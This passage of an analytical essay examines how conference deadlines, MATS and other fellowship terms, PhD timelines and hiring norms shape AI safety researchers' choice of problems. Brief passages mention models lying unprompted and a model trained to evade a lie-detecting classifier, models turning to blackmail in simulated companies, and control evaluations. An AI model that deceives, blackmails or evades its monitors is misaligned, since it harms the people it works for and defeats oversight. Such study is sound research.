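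Many safety researchers do not submit to machine learning conferences, so they avoid both the deadlines and the reviewers. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Fear that reviewers would reject work on hard problems was not among these reasons.

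Conference records cannot show whether people who ignore the deadlines choose larger problems, because those people's work does not appear in them. People who skip conferences also miss out on reviewers who know the older literature and could briefly point out existing methods. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability seldom engage with mainstream venues and so tend to reinvent such methods.

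### AI-written papers

According to STOC's figures, ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before and five times as many as for 2025. If ICLR accepts no more papers than last year, only about 9% will get in. A strong paper's chance of acceptance should fall less than that suggests, because many of the extra submissions are probably weak, but reviewers still have to sort through them.

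The field was growing quickly before AI could write papers. ICLR's organisers say AI has made it far easier to produce "paper-shaped objects" on subjects their authors do not understand. They also think current AI systems have poor taste in research questions, and they cite a post in which another conference's organisers coined the word "slopterpretability" for worthless AI-written interpretability research.

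At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author on the list of reviewers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among the authors. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) describes a similar influx in natural language processing, where 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. Both groups include ordinary beginners, so neither figure counts AI-written papers, and ICLR's organisers call many of the submissions in their group excellent.

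STOC's organisers expect more mediocre papers, but they also describe AI tools that help people solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Experts still have to check a correct proof from such an author, and the author may be unable to answer their questions.

Reviewers also use AI, and rules have done little to stop them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy allowing limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, so the experiment could not show what would happen if reviewers stopped. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues)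 reports that ICML caught 506 reviewers breaking the rules and rejected 497 papers as punishment.

By reducing the work a paper takes, AI could either weaken or strengthen the pull toward proxy problems. If an evaluator wants one publication a year and AI cuts the work for it from six months to one, a researcher can spend the five months saved on a harder problem. But evaluators usually compare candidates with each other, so if everyone else's output rises, a researcher who publishes one paper a year to make time for a hard problem falls further behind. Evaluators might also stop trusting publication counts and start reading the work, which would help people with good partial results. Judging by the submission figures, many researchers seem so far to have used the time saved to write more papers.

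### Proposed reforms

Most of the rules that conferences adopted in 2026 ration reviewers' time. ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, only one of which can be a paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. The computer vision conference CVPR has a similar one-paper limit and caps submissions at 25 per author. STOC allows five papers per author, publishes every submission under its authors' names and requires a video for each. It publishes submissions partly to discourage "unfinished drafts rushed to meet the deadline".

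Such caps may most restrict people outside the usual career path. The one-paper limit will hardly affect a fellow whose mentor publishes regularly at these conferences, but an independent safety group that has posted only on forums can submit just one paper per round. The group might then choose its most ambitious work or whatever looks most likely to be accepted.

Zhong doubts that per-author caps will reduce submissions much, because teams can remove a busy co-author's name and submit the paper anyway. He argues that the underlying problem is that authors lose nothing by submitting unready work or resubmitting rejected papers without fixing them. He proposes a system of points that researchers would earn by reviewing and could use at any major conference. A standard review might earn one point, and 50 points would get a disputed paper an extra expert reviewer. That could help unusual research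 if the expert understood it, though a newcomer would need a long time to earn enough points.

Chen and colleagues propose a single global system that reviews papers all year, with regional meetings of 50 to 200 people where authors would present their work. A team could then submit when its project was ready, and after a rejection it would not have to choose between revising the paper in six days and waiting several months.

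Natural language processing has already partly done this through ACL Rolling Review, which takes papers in repeated rounds and serves several conferences. But it also receives more submissions than it can handle. From October 2026, each paper must come with a qualified person willing to review or help run the process, and papers without one enter a lottery for any spare places. More frequent rounds make missing a deadline less harmful, but employers and funders can still judge researchers by how many papers they publish.

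## What fellowship records show about projects fitted to one term

Fellows work to shorter deadlines than conference authors do, so fellowship records are a good place to check whether short terms turn researchers toward proxy problems. The fullest records come from MATS, the largest programme, which planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026.

### How a MATS fellow gets a project

MATS chooses mentors first, then lets them choose fellows who suit their research. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when the programme expected to take 80. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues list the criteria for choosing mentors a year earlier, including how much a research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk and whether it might lead to a new paradigm. They also worried that a programme with about 60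 fellows, in a field of about 500 technical researchers, could tilt the whole field toward one style of research. These criteria don't obviously favour small problems.

Mentors then decide much of what each fellow works on. In one large group of mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start of the term. Fellows try some out for about a week, and from the second week each works on a project led by the person who pitched it. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and let fellows choose their tactics. Even in agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study when people can justifiably trust an AI system, the mentor aims to settle on a topic with each fellow by week two.

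Many fellows may therefore never face the choice in Wentworth's model between a hard problem and an easier one. If the length of the term narrows a project, it is probably because the mentor has to think of something a newcomer can do in ten weeks. This can work well, since someone who has spent years on a hard problem should be better than a newcomer at picking out a useful piece of it. The piece is a stepping stone if the mentor goes on to use the result. MATS's retrospectives include counts of papers and jobs, but not of how often mentors use fellows' results.

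In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni gave fellows' midway research plans a median grade of 76 out of 100, and audiences gave their final talks 86. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most see a research manager weekly, so the programme can observe their effort. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, observing effort removes the need to penalise researchers when risky projects fail.

### From eight weeks to twelve

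The main term at MATS lasted eight weeks in summer 2023 and ten the following winter. It lasted twelve weeks in summer 2026 and ten that autumn, when MATS moved to three cohorts a year. The next term, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, will again last twelve weeks.

Each term in the new calendar ends shortly before a big conference deadline. The autumn term ended on 4 December, seven weeks before ICML papers are due. The summer term ended about a month before ICLR's deadline, and the winter term will end about a month before NeurIPS's if that deadline stays in early May. The timing may be a coincidence, but it means a fellow with a nearly finished paper always has somewhere to submit it within a couple of months.

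No published comparison shows whether fellows took on larger problems as the term grew. A lack of publications was still holding back MATS fellows after the eight-week term, and after the first ten-week term over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Two extra weeks could hardly have solved this problem, since conference review alone takes months.

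### What fellows had after ten weeks

In the winter 2023–24 MATS program, 52% of the final talks featured interpretability research. The choice of mentors is a simpler explanation for this than streetlighting, the habit of choosing problems because they are easy to study. Neel Nanda alone brought in 10 of the 63 fellows, all to work on interpretability. Critics could still suspect streetlighting, because a researcher can get a measurable result about a small network within weeks. MATS said afterwards that it wanted interpretability to be less dominant.

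A project's topic is a poor guide to its scope. *Why I funded PIBBSS* counts interpretability, evaluations and agent foundations as basic research, and estimates that such work makes up about half of the technical work MATS supports. A critic could describe many of the same projects as tractable experiments on today's models. Choosing between these descriptions requires reading the projects and asking what each would have changed if it had succeeded.

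Mentors assessed 56 of the 63 fellows at the end of the term. They judged 77% able to write a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% able to get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16% able to found a research organisation. These are opinions about ability, so they do not show how many fellows had such a paper, or even a project that could become one. A fellow could achieve any of the three without having picked an important problem, although the skills MATS tries to teach include choosing directions well and knowing when to abandon one. Fellows thought their own research taste had improved by 1.35 points out of ten.

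By spring 2026, a tracker of alumni publications listed 51 people whose last MATS term was that winter's programme or its extension, and 33 of them (65%) had published at least one paper. The tracker counts papers at any venue and in any author position, so the share with a first-author paper at a top conference cannot be higher and is probably much lower.

### What the extension added

After the ten weeks, 50 of the 63 fellows applied to the extension phase and MATS accepted 36. Fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and a grant from an outside funder. The extension ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024 and had little formal structure.

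Almost all of these fellows applied for the MATS extension because they wanted to continue their research. They told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum during the ten weeks and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only part of the programme in which they produced legible work. This is good evidence that ten weeks is too short for a conference paper, at least for these fellows and with the tools of early 2024. It also means that most had not simply chosen a project small enough to finish in that time.

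During the extension, NeurIPS papers were due on 22 May, and papers for an interpretability workshop at ICML were due a week later. MATS staff wrote that such deadlines tend to be important milestones for fellows and to "shape their approach and focus". A fellow aiming for NeurIPS had just over seven weeks of the extension before the deadline, or about seventeen weeks of work in all. The staff thought many fellows would benefit from planning around conference dates, and considered adding optional milestones to match. They did not record whether anyone switched to an easier problem to meet a deadline, and shaping a fellow's focus could just mean deciding which experiments to finish by May.

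Fellows mostly used the extra months to finish what they had started. They described using the main term to encounter ideas and start a project, and the extension to run the remaining experiments and write them up. One fellow, Sara Price, valued the extension for nearly the opposite reason, saying "it gives you more time to explore independently". But most fellows had already chosen a problem when the extra time came, so it could improve the result without changing the choice. A longer term can affect that choice only if the fellow, or the mentor who proposes the project, expects the extra time from the start.

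About 75% of extension fellows published their research, counting blog posts and code. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear, because the retrospective gives 57% once as a share of those who published and once as a share of the whole group. If the first is correct, the share of the whole group would be 43%. MATS's information came from staff and from two surveys, answered by 16 and 18 of the 36 fellows, and fellows with output to report may have been more likely to reply. Fellows split evenly into those whose output fell short of, met or exceeded their goals.

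The tracker covers more people. Its counts appear in *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of a larger analysis of MATS data from May 2026.

| Cohort | Published, main term only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
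| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Across the four cohorts, 75% of fellows with an extension had published, compared with 59% of those without. The gap reflects both extra time and selection, because MATS gave extensions to fellows whose projects already looked promising and who would probably have published more anyway. The most recent cohort has also had less time to publish.

Extensions have also become more common. In the table, about half of the fellows from winter 2023–24 had one, compared with 78% of those from summer 2025. MATS itself now funds extensions of six to twelve months, and about three-quarters of fellows receive one. Most fellows therefore have nine to fifteen months in total, and the twelve-week term works more like a first stage than a complete fellowship. But they aren't guaranteed an extension when they choose a project.

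MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants, but this rate does not rule out strong selection against hard problems. If a fifth of applicants worked on hard problems, rejecting all of them and accepting everyone else would also give 80%. In a less extreme case, accepting 40% of that group and 90% of the rest would give the same overall rate and halve the group's share, from 20% of applicants to 10% of those accepted. Only acceptance rates by type of project would show whether hard problems are selected against.

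### Whether good plans lead to good results

The tracker figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses of applications, mentor ratings and alumni records. It names no author, but somebody working at or for MATS presumably produced it, because it uses MATS's internal, anonymised data and makes recommendations for the programme's own admissions. Its summaries do not always match its numbers. According to one summary, information from applications explains at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the figures it gives for three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. The figures below are therefore from its tables.

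One of the analyses, *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, uses rank correlations to compare reviewers' scores for the research plans with what happened later. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation.

| Cohort | Correlation with mentor's rating | Correlation with having published | Correlation with number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
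| Winter 2026 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All six correlations with publications are close to zero, and both figures for summer 2025 are negative, although the accompanying text calls the correlations "generally positive". The text also describes the correlation with mentors' ratings as weakening from cohort to cohort, but each cohort had only 72 to 98 fellows, so a steady correlation of about 0.13 could easily have produced all three figures. The last cohort had been out of the programme for only a few months, and 12 of its 87 listed fellows had published anything.

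These correlations suggest that a funder could learn little from a plan's grade about how mentors would later judge the project. They do not test whether writing a plan makes a vague project concrete, as defenders of milestones say, because every fellow had to write one. In 2024 a good plan was one of the conditions for an extension. If the grades were as uninformative then, that part of the selection was close to random and would not have favoured easy problems.

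The correlation between reviewers' scores for research plans and later publications is close to zero. Critics might expect it to be negative, with ambitious plans scoring well and then producing fewer papers. That pattern could still exist within the total scores, because reviewers presumably give credit for both importance and feasibility, which could affect publication in opposite ways. The newest scoring scheme seems to cover both a project's potential to reduce AI risk and the quality of its execution, so MATS could compare the marks for risk reduction alone with later papers. A clearly negative correlation would be the best evidence so far that fellows publish less when they choose important problems.

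Mentors' ratings don't help much in judging problem choice either. A single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the qualities they rate, so a fellow who runs experiments well probably also gets good marks for judgement.

Fellowships may begin selecting for easily assessed output at the application stage. Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record were the most consistent predictor of whether the fellow would publish later, and the analysis recommends that MATS keep asking about it. This makes sense for a programme with few places, but it disadvantages an applicant who has spent two years on a hard problem and has no paper yet.

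### Other fellowships

Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and aims for a public output such as a paper. As at MATS, mentors pitch ideas and fellows work with them to choose and shape a project. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Fellows have built a tool for tracing the steps a model takes toward an answer, discovered subliminal learning, and tested whether 16 leading models would turn to harmful behaviour such as blackmail in simulated companies.

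These projects seem to be more than small additions to existing benchmarks, so a few months can evidently be enough for a new kind of experiment. The fellows also had close supervision from Anthropic's researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing. A newcomer who joins a research programme that experienced people have spent years building can get further in four months than one who starts alone. Anthropic's list is also a selection of successes, all of them empirical, as the programme requires.

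SPAR, which pairs mentees with mentors on research projects, ends with a demo day, and its *Research program for AI risks* tells applicants that most projects result in papers. A newcomer who reads that will reasonably expect to need one. For spring 2026, SPAR listed a project on where the world's AI chips are, which governments would need to know to verify an agreement on AI. The project's aim was to assess how well anyone can currently locate the chips and what it would take to do better. This is a sensible way to fit a large question into a short term, and it helps answer that question if somebody later carries out the better count.

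Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* has a shorter term than MATS, but not all of its topics are narrow. One mentor proposed running control evaluations in more complicated settings, which extends existing work. Another proposed geopolitical power and superintelligence, a subject that could occupy a research institute for years. The short term evidently does not stop mentors from proposing large subjects, though the question a fellow ends up answering may be much narrower than the proposed topic.

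At AI Safety Camp, research leads propose projects and recruit people to work on them. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a supporter estimated that four of the six people on their interpretability team had attended a camp. This suggests that the camp is a useful way into the field but gives little information about the problems people worked on there.

Differences in output between programmes are hard to attribute to term length because the programmes also differ in who takes part. PIBBSS, which recruits researchers from other disciplines, reported more sophisticated and complete work from its 2024 summer fellowship and credited this to having more senior fellows. Someone with ten years' experience in another science can do more in three months than an undergraduate can.

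In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in December 2026 and labelled each with research themes. Garg treats every project as a senior researcher's bet on where to train the next group of people. Counting projects by theme can show whether fellowships neglect a subject, but not whether a project within that subject addresses a hard problem or only a proxy for it. The count also covers projects as mentors offered them, before anyone had to cut them down to fit a term.

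At least one fellowship track, the MATS track for foundational work in mathematics and philosophy, deliberately aims at harder problems. It is based on the assumption that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems in AI safety, and MATS looks for lasting conceptual progress instead of results on today's models. A short fellowship therefore need not exclude such work. In ten or twelve weeks, a fellow might make progress or might only learn what the problem is, depending heavily on what they already know. Learning the problem could still be worthwhile if an extension follows.

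### The dispute over who gets in and what they work on

Some critics think that MATS increasingly attracts people who are good at meeting its admission criteria, whether or not they care about the underlying problems. A reply on behalf of the programme, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, cites its acceptance rate, which fell from 33% of applicants in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). A critic answered that the rate would also fall if more people were tailoring their applications to the criteria. The falling rate is consistent with both explanations.

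According to the reply, measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentor ratings, had also risen consistently. The 2026 analysis does not support this for mentor ratings, which averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in each of four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, which would hide a gain. The analysis also found that scores on a coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them. One person who had met fellows from summer 2023 and summer 2025 recalled fewer very weak people in the later group, but also fewer deeply impressive ones.

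More relevant to problem choice, the reply concedes that MATS mostly places "Iterators", its name for researchers who advance a line of work through repeated experiments. The share of fellows who lean strongly toward being "Connectors", who link theoretical ideas to new lines of experiment, seems to have fallen over time, though their number has generally risen because cohorts have grown. If progress on hard problems depends on how many people work on them, MATS has probably helped. The falling share could still hurt those people if they must compete with a growing number of productive experimenters for the same grants and jobs.

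People also disagree about whether some fellows' papers concern safety at all, partly because one result can serve several purposes. Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that identified vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts. Anthropic presents this as a warning that profitable autonomous attacks are now feasible, but a sceptic could call it ordinary security research that somebody else would soon have done. A longer term might let a fellow study a larger part of the problem, but it would not resolve that argument, because mentors and admissions staff decide which problems count as safety.

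### What coding agents change

AI coding agents, which write, run and debug programs with little supervision, should let fellows fit more experiments into a term, but no fellowship has published data on how many more. The ICLR organisers guessed that project times may have halved, but they were referring to experienced authors.

Suppose a fellow on a ten-week term spends two weeks settling on a project, five building and running experiments, and three interpreting and presenting the results. If coding agents halve the time spent building and running experiments, the fellow gains two and a half weeks, slightly more than a twelve-week term would add. A fellow on a conceptual problem who needs only one week of programming gains half a week. Coding agents could therefore make experimental proxies even more attractive compared with hard conceptual problems, although both become easier. The difference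 may be smaller for mathematical work, since AI tools already help people solve open theoretical problems, as the organisers of STOC described.

Rising computing budgets suggest that programmes expect more experiments per week. MATS gave fellows $12,000 for the summer 2026 term, or about $4,000 a month. It offered $8,000 a month in autumn 2026, and up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks for winter 2027. The increase may also reflect the cost of using the agents. Either way, a project that needed too many training runs for a fellow in 2024 may fit comfortably now.

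Employers may raise their expectations just as fast, which would use up the time saved. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that automation was raising the standard for what people have to contribute.

### A comparison that would isolate length

MATS has varied the length of its term within a single year, from twelve weeks to ten and back. To compare the share of hard problems in the three cohorts, experts could rate each research plan without knowing which term it came from. Including only mentors who took part in all three terms would remove most of the differences between research agendas. Because coding agents improve steadily, better tools would be an unlikely explanation if the share fell in the ten-week autumn term and recovered in January, when the term returned to twelve weeks.

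The two-week difference is probably too small for this comparison to work. With 120 fellows in each of two cohorts, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 36% in the share working on hard problems, and would probably miss a much smaller rise. The autumn term also introduced new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, so the cohorts differ in other ways.

MATS could create a larger contrast by randomly guaranteeing the extension to half of the incoming fellows and letting the others apply as usual. Because about three-quarters of fellows already continue, many in the second group would also expect an extension, so the trial would measure the value of certainty more than the value of extra months. Ruling out extensions for the second group would give a clearer answer, but it would deny them to people who had earned them. Either way, MATS would have to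 tell mentors about the arrangement before they pitched their projects.

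## PhD timelines, publication counts and hiring

Students have less room to work on a hard problem during a PhD when they need, or think they need, more papers to get into a programme and find a job afterwards.

### The least publishable unit

*The publishing game* (Broad, 1981), a commentary in *Science*, used the phrase "least publishable unit" for the smallest piece of work that a journal will accept. According to *Evaluation by Citation*, the commentary reported that papers were getting shorter and that scholars preferred publishing four short ones to one long one. *Publish and perish* retells Broad's example of James Watson, whom Harvard promoted to associate professor on the strength of 18 papers, including the one on the structure of DNA. By the time of the retelling, most candidates were said to need 50 or even 100.

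Splitting one result into three papers triples a researcher's publication count without any extra research. The effect on the research depends on where the result is split. In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student has eighteen months to find out whether the lie detector described earlier, a classifier trained on lies a model was instructed to tell, would also catch lies it tells without instruction. The student could do this as one project or aim for a conference paper every six months.

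| Part of the work | Weeks in the single project | In the three-paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Collect instructed lies and train the classifier | 16 | Paper 1 |
| Build situations in which models lie unprompted | 24 | Dropped |
| Test the classifier on those lies and explain its failures | 20 | Dropped |
| Train a model to evade the classifier, then test again | 10 | Paper 3, on instructed lies only |
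| Try more models and more trivia topics | 0 | Paper 2 |
| Write up and answer reviewers | 8 | 18 (six per paper) |

Writing and review take six of the 26 weeks in each six-month slot, which leaves 20 for research. The most important test depends on building situations in which models lie unprompted, and that takes 24 weeks, so it doesn't fit into any slot. The student covers more models and topics instead. All three papers could be correct and useful without answering the original question.

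The harm in this example comes from spacing the papers evenly, and publishing in parts need not cause it. If the student published the classifier after six months and spent the remaining year on one more paper, they would have time to build the situations and run the test on unprompted lies. They would only have to drop the work on evasion. Other researchers could also spot a flaw in the classifier a year earlier.

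### How common splitting is

Estimates of how many researchers salami-slice, or split one study's results across several papers, vary widely with the wording of the question. In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, only about 8% of respondents admitted to it, but the question specified slicing "at the expense of scientific quality". Even with that wording, more than 35% saw little or no problem with it.

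*Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher figures from a 2018 survey of researchers. In Denmark, 44% admitted slicing in recent papers, as did 46% across four other countries. Many may have done so only occasionally, because the estimated frequency of the questionable practices in the survey was on average about a third of the share of people admitting to them. Perceived pressure was the strongest predictor among the features of the research system in the survey. Only 22% of the Danish researchers and 4% of the others completed the survey, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

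PhD students, whom that survey left out, may be even more willing. In *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas*, Nguyen, Sharp and colleagues (2023) gave 630 students short scenarios in which a fictional student had to choose between good practice and a dubious shortcut. In the scenario on slicing, 66% chose to split the results, the highest share for any of the ten shortcuts. Roughly 60 students would have seen that scenario first, and choosing for a fictional student had no consequences for them. The researchers also randomly told some students that a supervisor had not objected to the shortcut, and found no clear effect across the scenarios.

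Splitting projects is evidently common enough that a student who does it will not feel unusual. But none of these surveys looked at machine learning separately or recorded what researchers dropped when they split a project.

### Longer publication lists and larger teams

Young researchers' publication lists have grown, but more co-authorship could cause this even without more slicing. If three students who would each have written one paper alone instead put their names on all three, each lists three papers rather than one, although the group has produced no more.

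Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, separated the two explanations by dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, with larger shares for the first and last. The main analysis followed about 90,000 researchers at Western institutions through their first ten years of publishing. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, also divided the credit for computer science preprints, but gave every author an equal share and counted papers per year.

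| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after sharing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |
| Computer science | +53% | +80% | −15% |

The first five rows compare people who began publishing in 1996–1999 with those who began in 2011–2014. The computer science row compares all active authors in 2010–2012 with those in 2023–2025. *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) reached the same conclusion for earlier generations.

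These results count against the idea that young researchers are increasingly splitting their work into smaller papers, but they are compatible with the practice having been common all along. Leibel also notes that life-science papers from 2013 contained more figures and far more supplementary material than those from the early 1990s, so the minimum amount of work needed for a paper may have grown. The main analysis includes only people who kept publishing for at least ten years, so it omits anyone who spent a PhD on a hard problem, published little and left. This omission matters if career clocks act mainly by determining who stays in research.

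In computer science, the average number of papers per author has stayed stable while the gap between authors has widened. Authors active in both 2021 and 2025 raised their yearly output by 41%, counting each paper as shared among its coauthors, but many newcomers with few papers held the overall average down. Among people who had been in the top 5% for first-author papers, the average rose by about a third between those years, but the median stayed at two a year. Li and colleagues therefore warn employers and funders against expecting more papers from everyone. Hiring committees may still expect more, because their applicants will include some of the minority whose output has risen sharply.

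### What PhD programmes ask for and what applicants believe

Stanford's *PhD Admissions* page asks computer science applicants to list their publications but sets no minimum number, though it gives a typical minimum grade average of 3.6 out of 4. The University of Pennsylvania's *Graduate Program Admissions Statistics* report the average grades of admitted students but not their publications. Neither source supports the belief that PhD applicants must already have a paper.

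Competition for PhD places gives applicants a reason to want a publication. The University of Pennsylvania received 924 applications for its computer science doctorate in 2020 and 1,508 in 2023, and the share it admitted fell from about 11% to 6%. Admission to AI groups is harder than average. Parenthetically Speaking's *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a guide by a professor who had read thousands of applications, described AI fields in 2021 as flooded with applicants and said that AI professors could be as selective as if they worked at a more prestigious university.

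The professor who picks a PhD student often also pays for them. *The PhD Application from a Faculty's Perspective* (2024) puts the cost at $500,000 to $600,000 over five to six years. A professor spending that much on someone they barely know will look for evidence of research ability, and a paper is easy to check. According to Dettmers's (2018) guide to machine learning applications, readers tend to assume that the first author did most of the work and the second author perhaps a quarter to a half, and they give less credit to anyone further down the list.

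Applicants tell each other that admission requirements are stricter than the ones universities publish. Jahin, who applied from industrial engineering, advises people aiming for the top 20 AI programmes to publish first-author papers, but adds that a single preprint can be enough if it shows depth. Such advice may describe successful applicants accurately and still mislead. It can lead applicants who believe that only the number of papers matters to choose projects that yield quick papers, even if the admissions committee would have preferred a more ambitious attempt.

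### What employers ask for

New professors need to have published much more. In *ICLR Points*, Luo (2025) examined 57 people who gave job talks at a leading US computer science department in 2024–25. Their first-author papers were worth about 7.5 points on average, where one point is the effort behind an average paper at a top machine learning conference. Over the median PhD of 5.7 years, that works out to one such paper every nine months. A student who spent three years on a single paper would have to produce the rest at one every five months.

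That overstates the pace for many candidates, because some had also worked as postdoctoral researchers and the AI candidates scored lower than those in computer systems. The figure also describes people a selective department invited, so it isn't a minimum. Firm numbers tend to circulate as personal advice. TU Darmstadt's *Symptoms of Success ... or of Achievement*, for example, repeats a robotics researcher's suggestion to its writer of one or two journal papers a year before tenure.

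Luo's points also show how much the expected size of a paper varies within computer science. Luo divided the number of professors in each area by the area's output and estimated that a paper on algorithms takes about three times as much effort as one in machine learning, and a paper on programming languages five times as much. These ratios measure the average number of professors per paper rather than difficulty. But students in these areas work in the same departments and presumably take about as long to finish their degrees, so the length of a PhD does not by itself force them to write many small papers. The custom of the field also matters, and most safety students publish in machine learning, where small papers are favoured.

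Outside universities, personal contact can replace a publication list. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers who apply, but that taking on somebody he already knows is much easier. A paper therefore helps most when the applicant has no connections. The MATS fellows who named their publication record as an obstacle were judging their own prospects, and an employer who trusts their mentor may care much less about it.

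This weakens the pressure on insiders to publish. It may not help unusual research, because people who already know each other often agree about which problems are worth working on.

### The debate over doing a safety PhD

The main argument for a PhD is that it gives researchers far more freedom than a ten-week fellowship. Parenthetically Speaking describes this freedom as almost unmatched for research, because a student can spend years on one project without worrying about its commercial value, and no manager can cancel it when a company's priorities change. American programmes also have no fixed end date, although students have to pass courses and exams along the way.

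Company researchers once had more of this freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial concerns, but that this would probably be harder today. Non-profits are a compromise, offering some academic freedom and more money, but they depend on a small number of donors.

A PhD student's freedom to choose problems depends on who funds the student. A university fellowship, meaning a personal stipend, usually comes with few conditions. A research assistantship is usually tied to a project or grant, so the student may have to meet a one- to three-year deadline set by the supervisor's funder. A supervisor who needs papers for the next grant application also has reason to prefer projects that will produce them. A student with secure funding and a patient supervisor can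 spend the whole PhD on a hard problem, while another in the same department may in practice be working to a series of short grants.

Critics of the PhD point to low pay and limited access to the most advanced models. The average computer science stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. Transformer adds that access varies within companies and that some employees have little more than academics do. Lack of access greatly hinders research that tests how the newest models behave, but hardly affects work on defining what it would mean for a model to deceive.

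A fast-moving field also makes a long degree risky. Parenthetically Speaking warns that hot topics in computer science rarely stay hot for more than five to seven years, about the length of a PhD. A student who begins with the most popular safety benchmark may graduate after researchers have stopped using it. Doctoral students therefore have a reason to choose questions that will outlast current models, while anyone who wants to study current models has a reason to do it outside a PhD program.

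A PhD helps partly by giving the student an experienced colleague, which a good fellowship also provides. Li and colleagues found that about 71% of new computer science authors whose first paper had an established co-author published again within three years, compared with 52% of those in teams of only newcomers. Established researchers choose promising partners, so their help probably explains only some of the gap.

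### Expected AI progress as a clock

A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 may not finish until 2033. Many safety researchers expect human-level AI before then. This expectation puts them under time pressure, as a career clock does, although nobody will evaluate them when the time is up. Hilton described how someone who expects such AI within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing."

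The disadvantage of a slow project depends on how likely human-level AI is to arrive each year. Suppose that chance stays the same every year until it arrives, and that safety work is useful only if researchers finish it before then. They can do one three-year project or three one-year projects in a row.

| Chance of arrival each year | One-year projects that the three-year project must be worth |
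|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 7.0 |

If AI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive before the long project ends. Yet to justify choosing it, the project needs to be only about a third more valuable than it would have to be without that risk. A researcher who thinks a hard problem matters ten times as much as a proxy should still choose the hard problem, provided three years would be enough to solve it. Short timelines are a strong argument against slow work only if AI will arrive very soon or the slow work was barely worth doing anyway.

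Short timelines to human-level AI are a stronger argument against long training. If human-level AI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, a new student has about a 19% chance of finishing a 5.7-year PhD before it arrives. If the annual chance is 10%, the student's chance of finishing first is about 55%. For a student who wants to become a professor and train others, most of the degree's value comes after graduation. A student who wants time for research gets much of the value earlier and can leave whenever a better opportunity appears.

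Expecting advanced AI soon can also make proxies less attractive. Researchers who doubt that academic careers will exist in ten years have little reason to build a publication record, and they cannot leave the hard question for later. Many of them may still choose quick experiments on current models, because those models most resemble the ones they worry about.

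## What safety funders ask for in proposals and milestones

A researcher applying for a grant usually has to describe the problem, the method and the expected results before doing any of the work. This requirement can lead the researcher to choose a proxy problem, and the payment terms can then make it expensive to switch to a better one.

### Four calls compared

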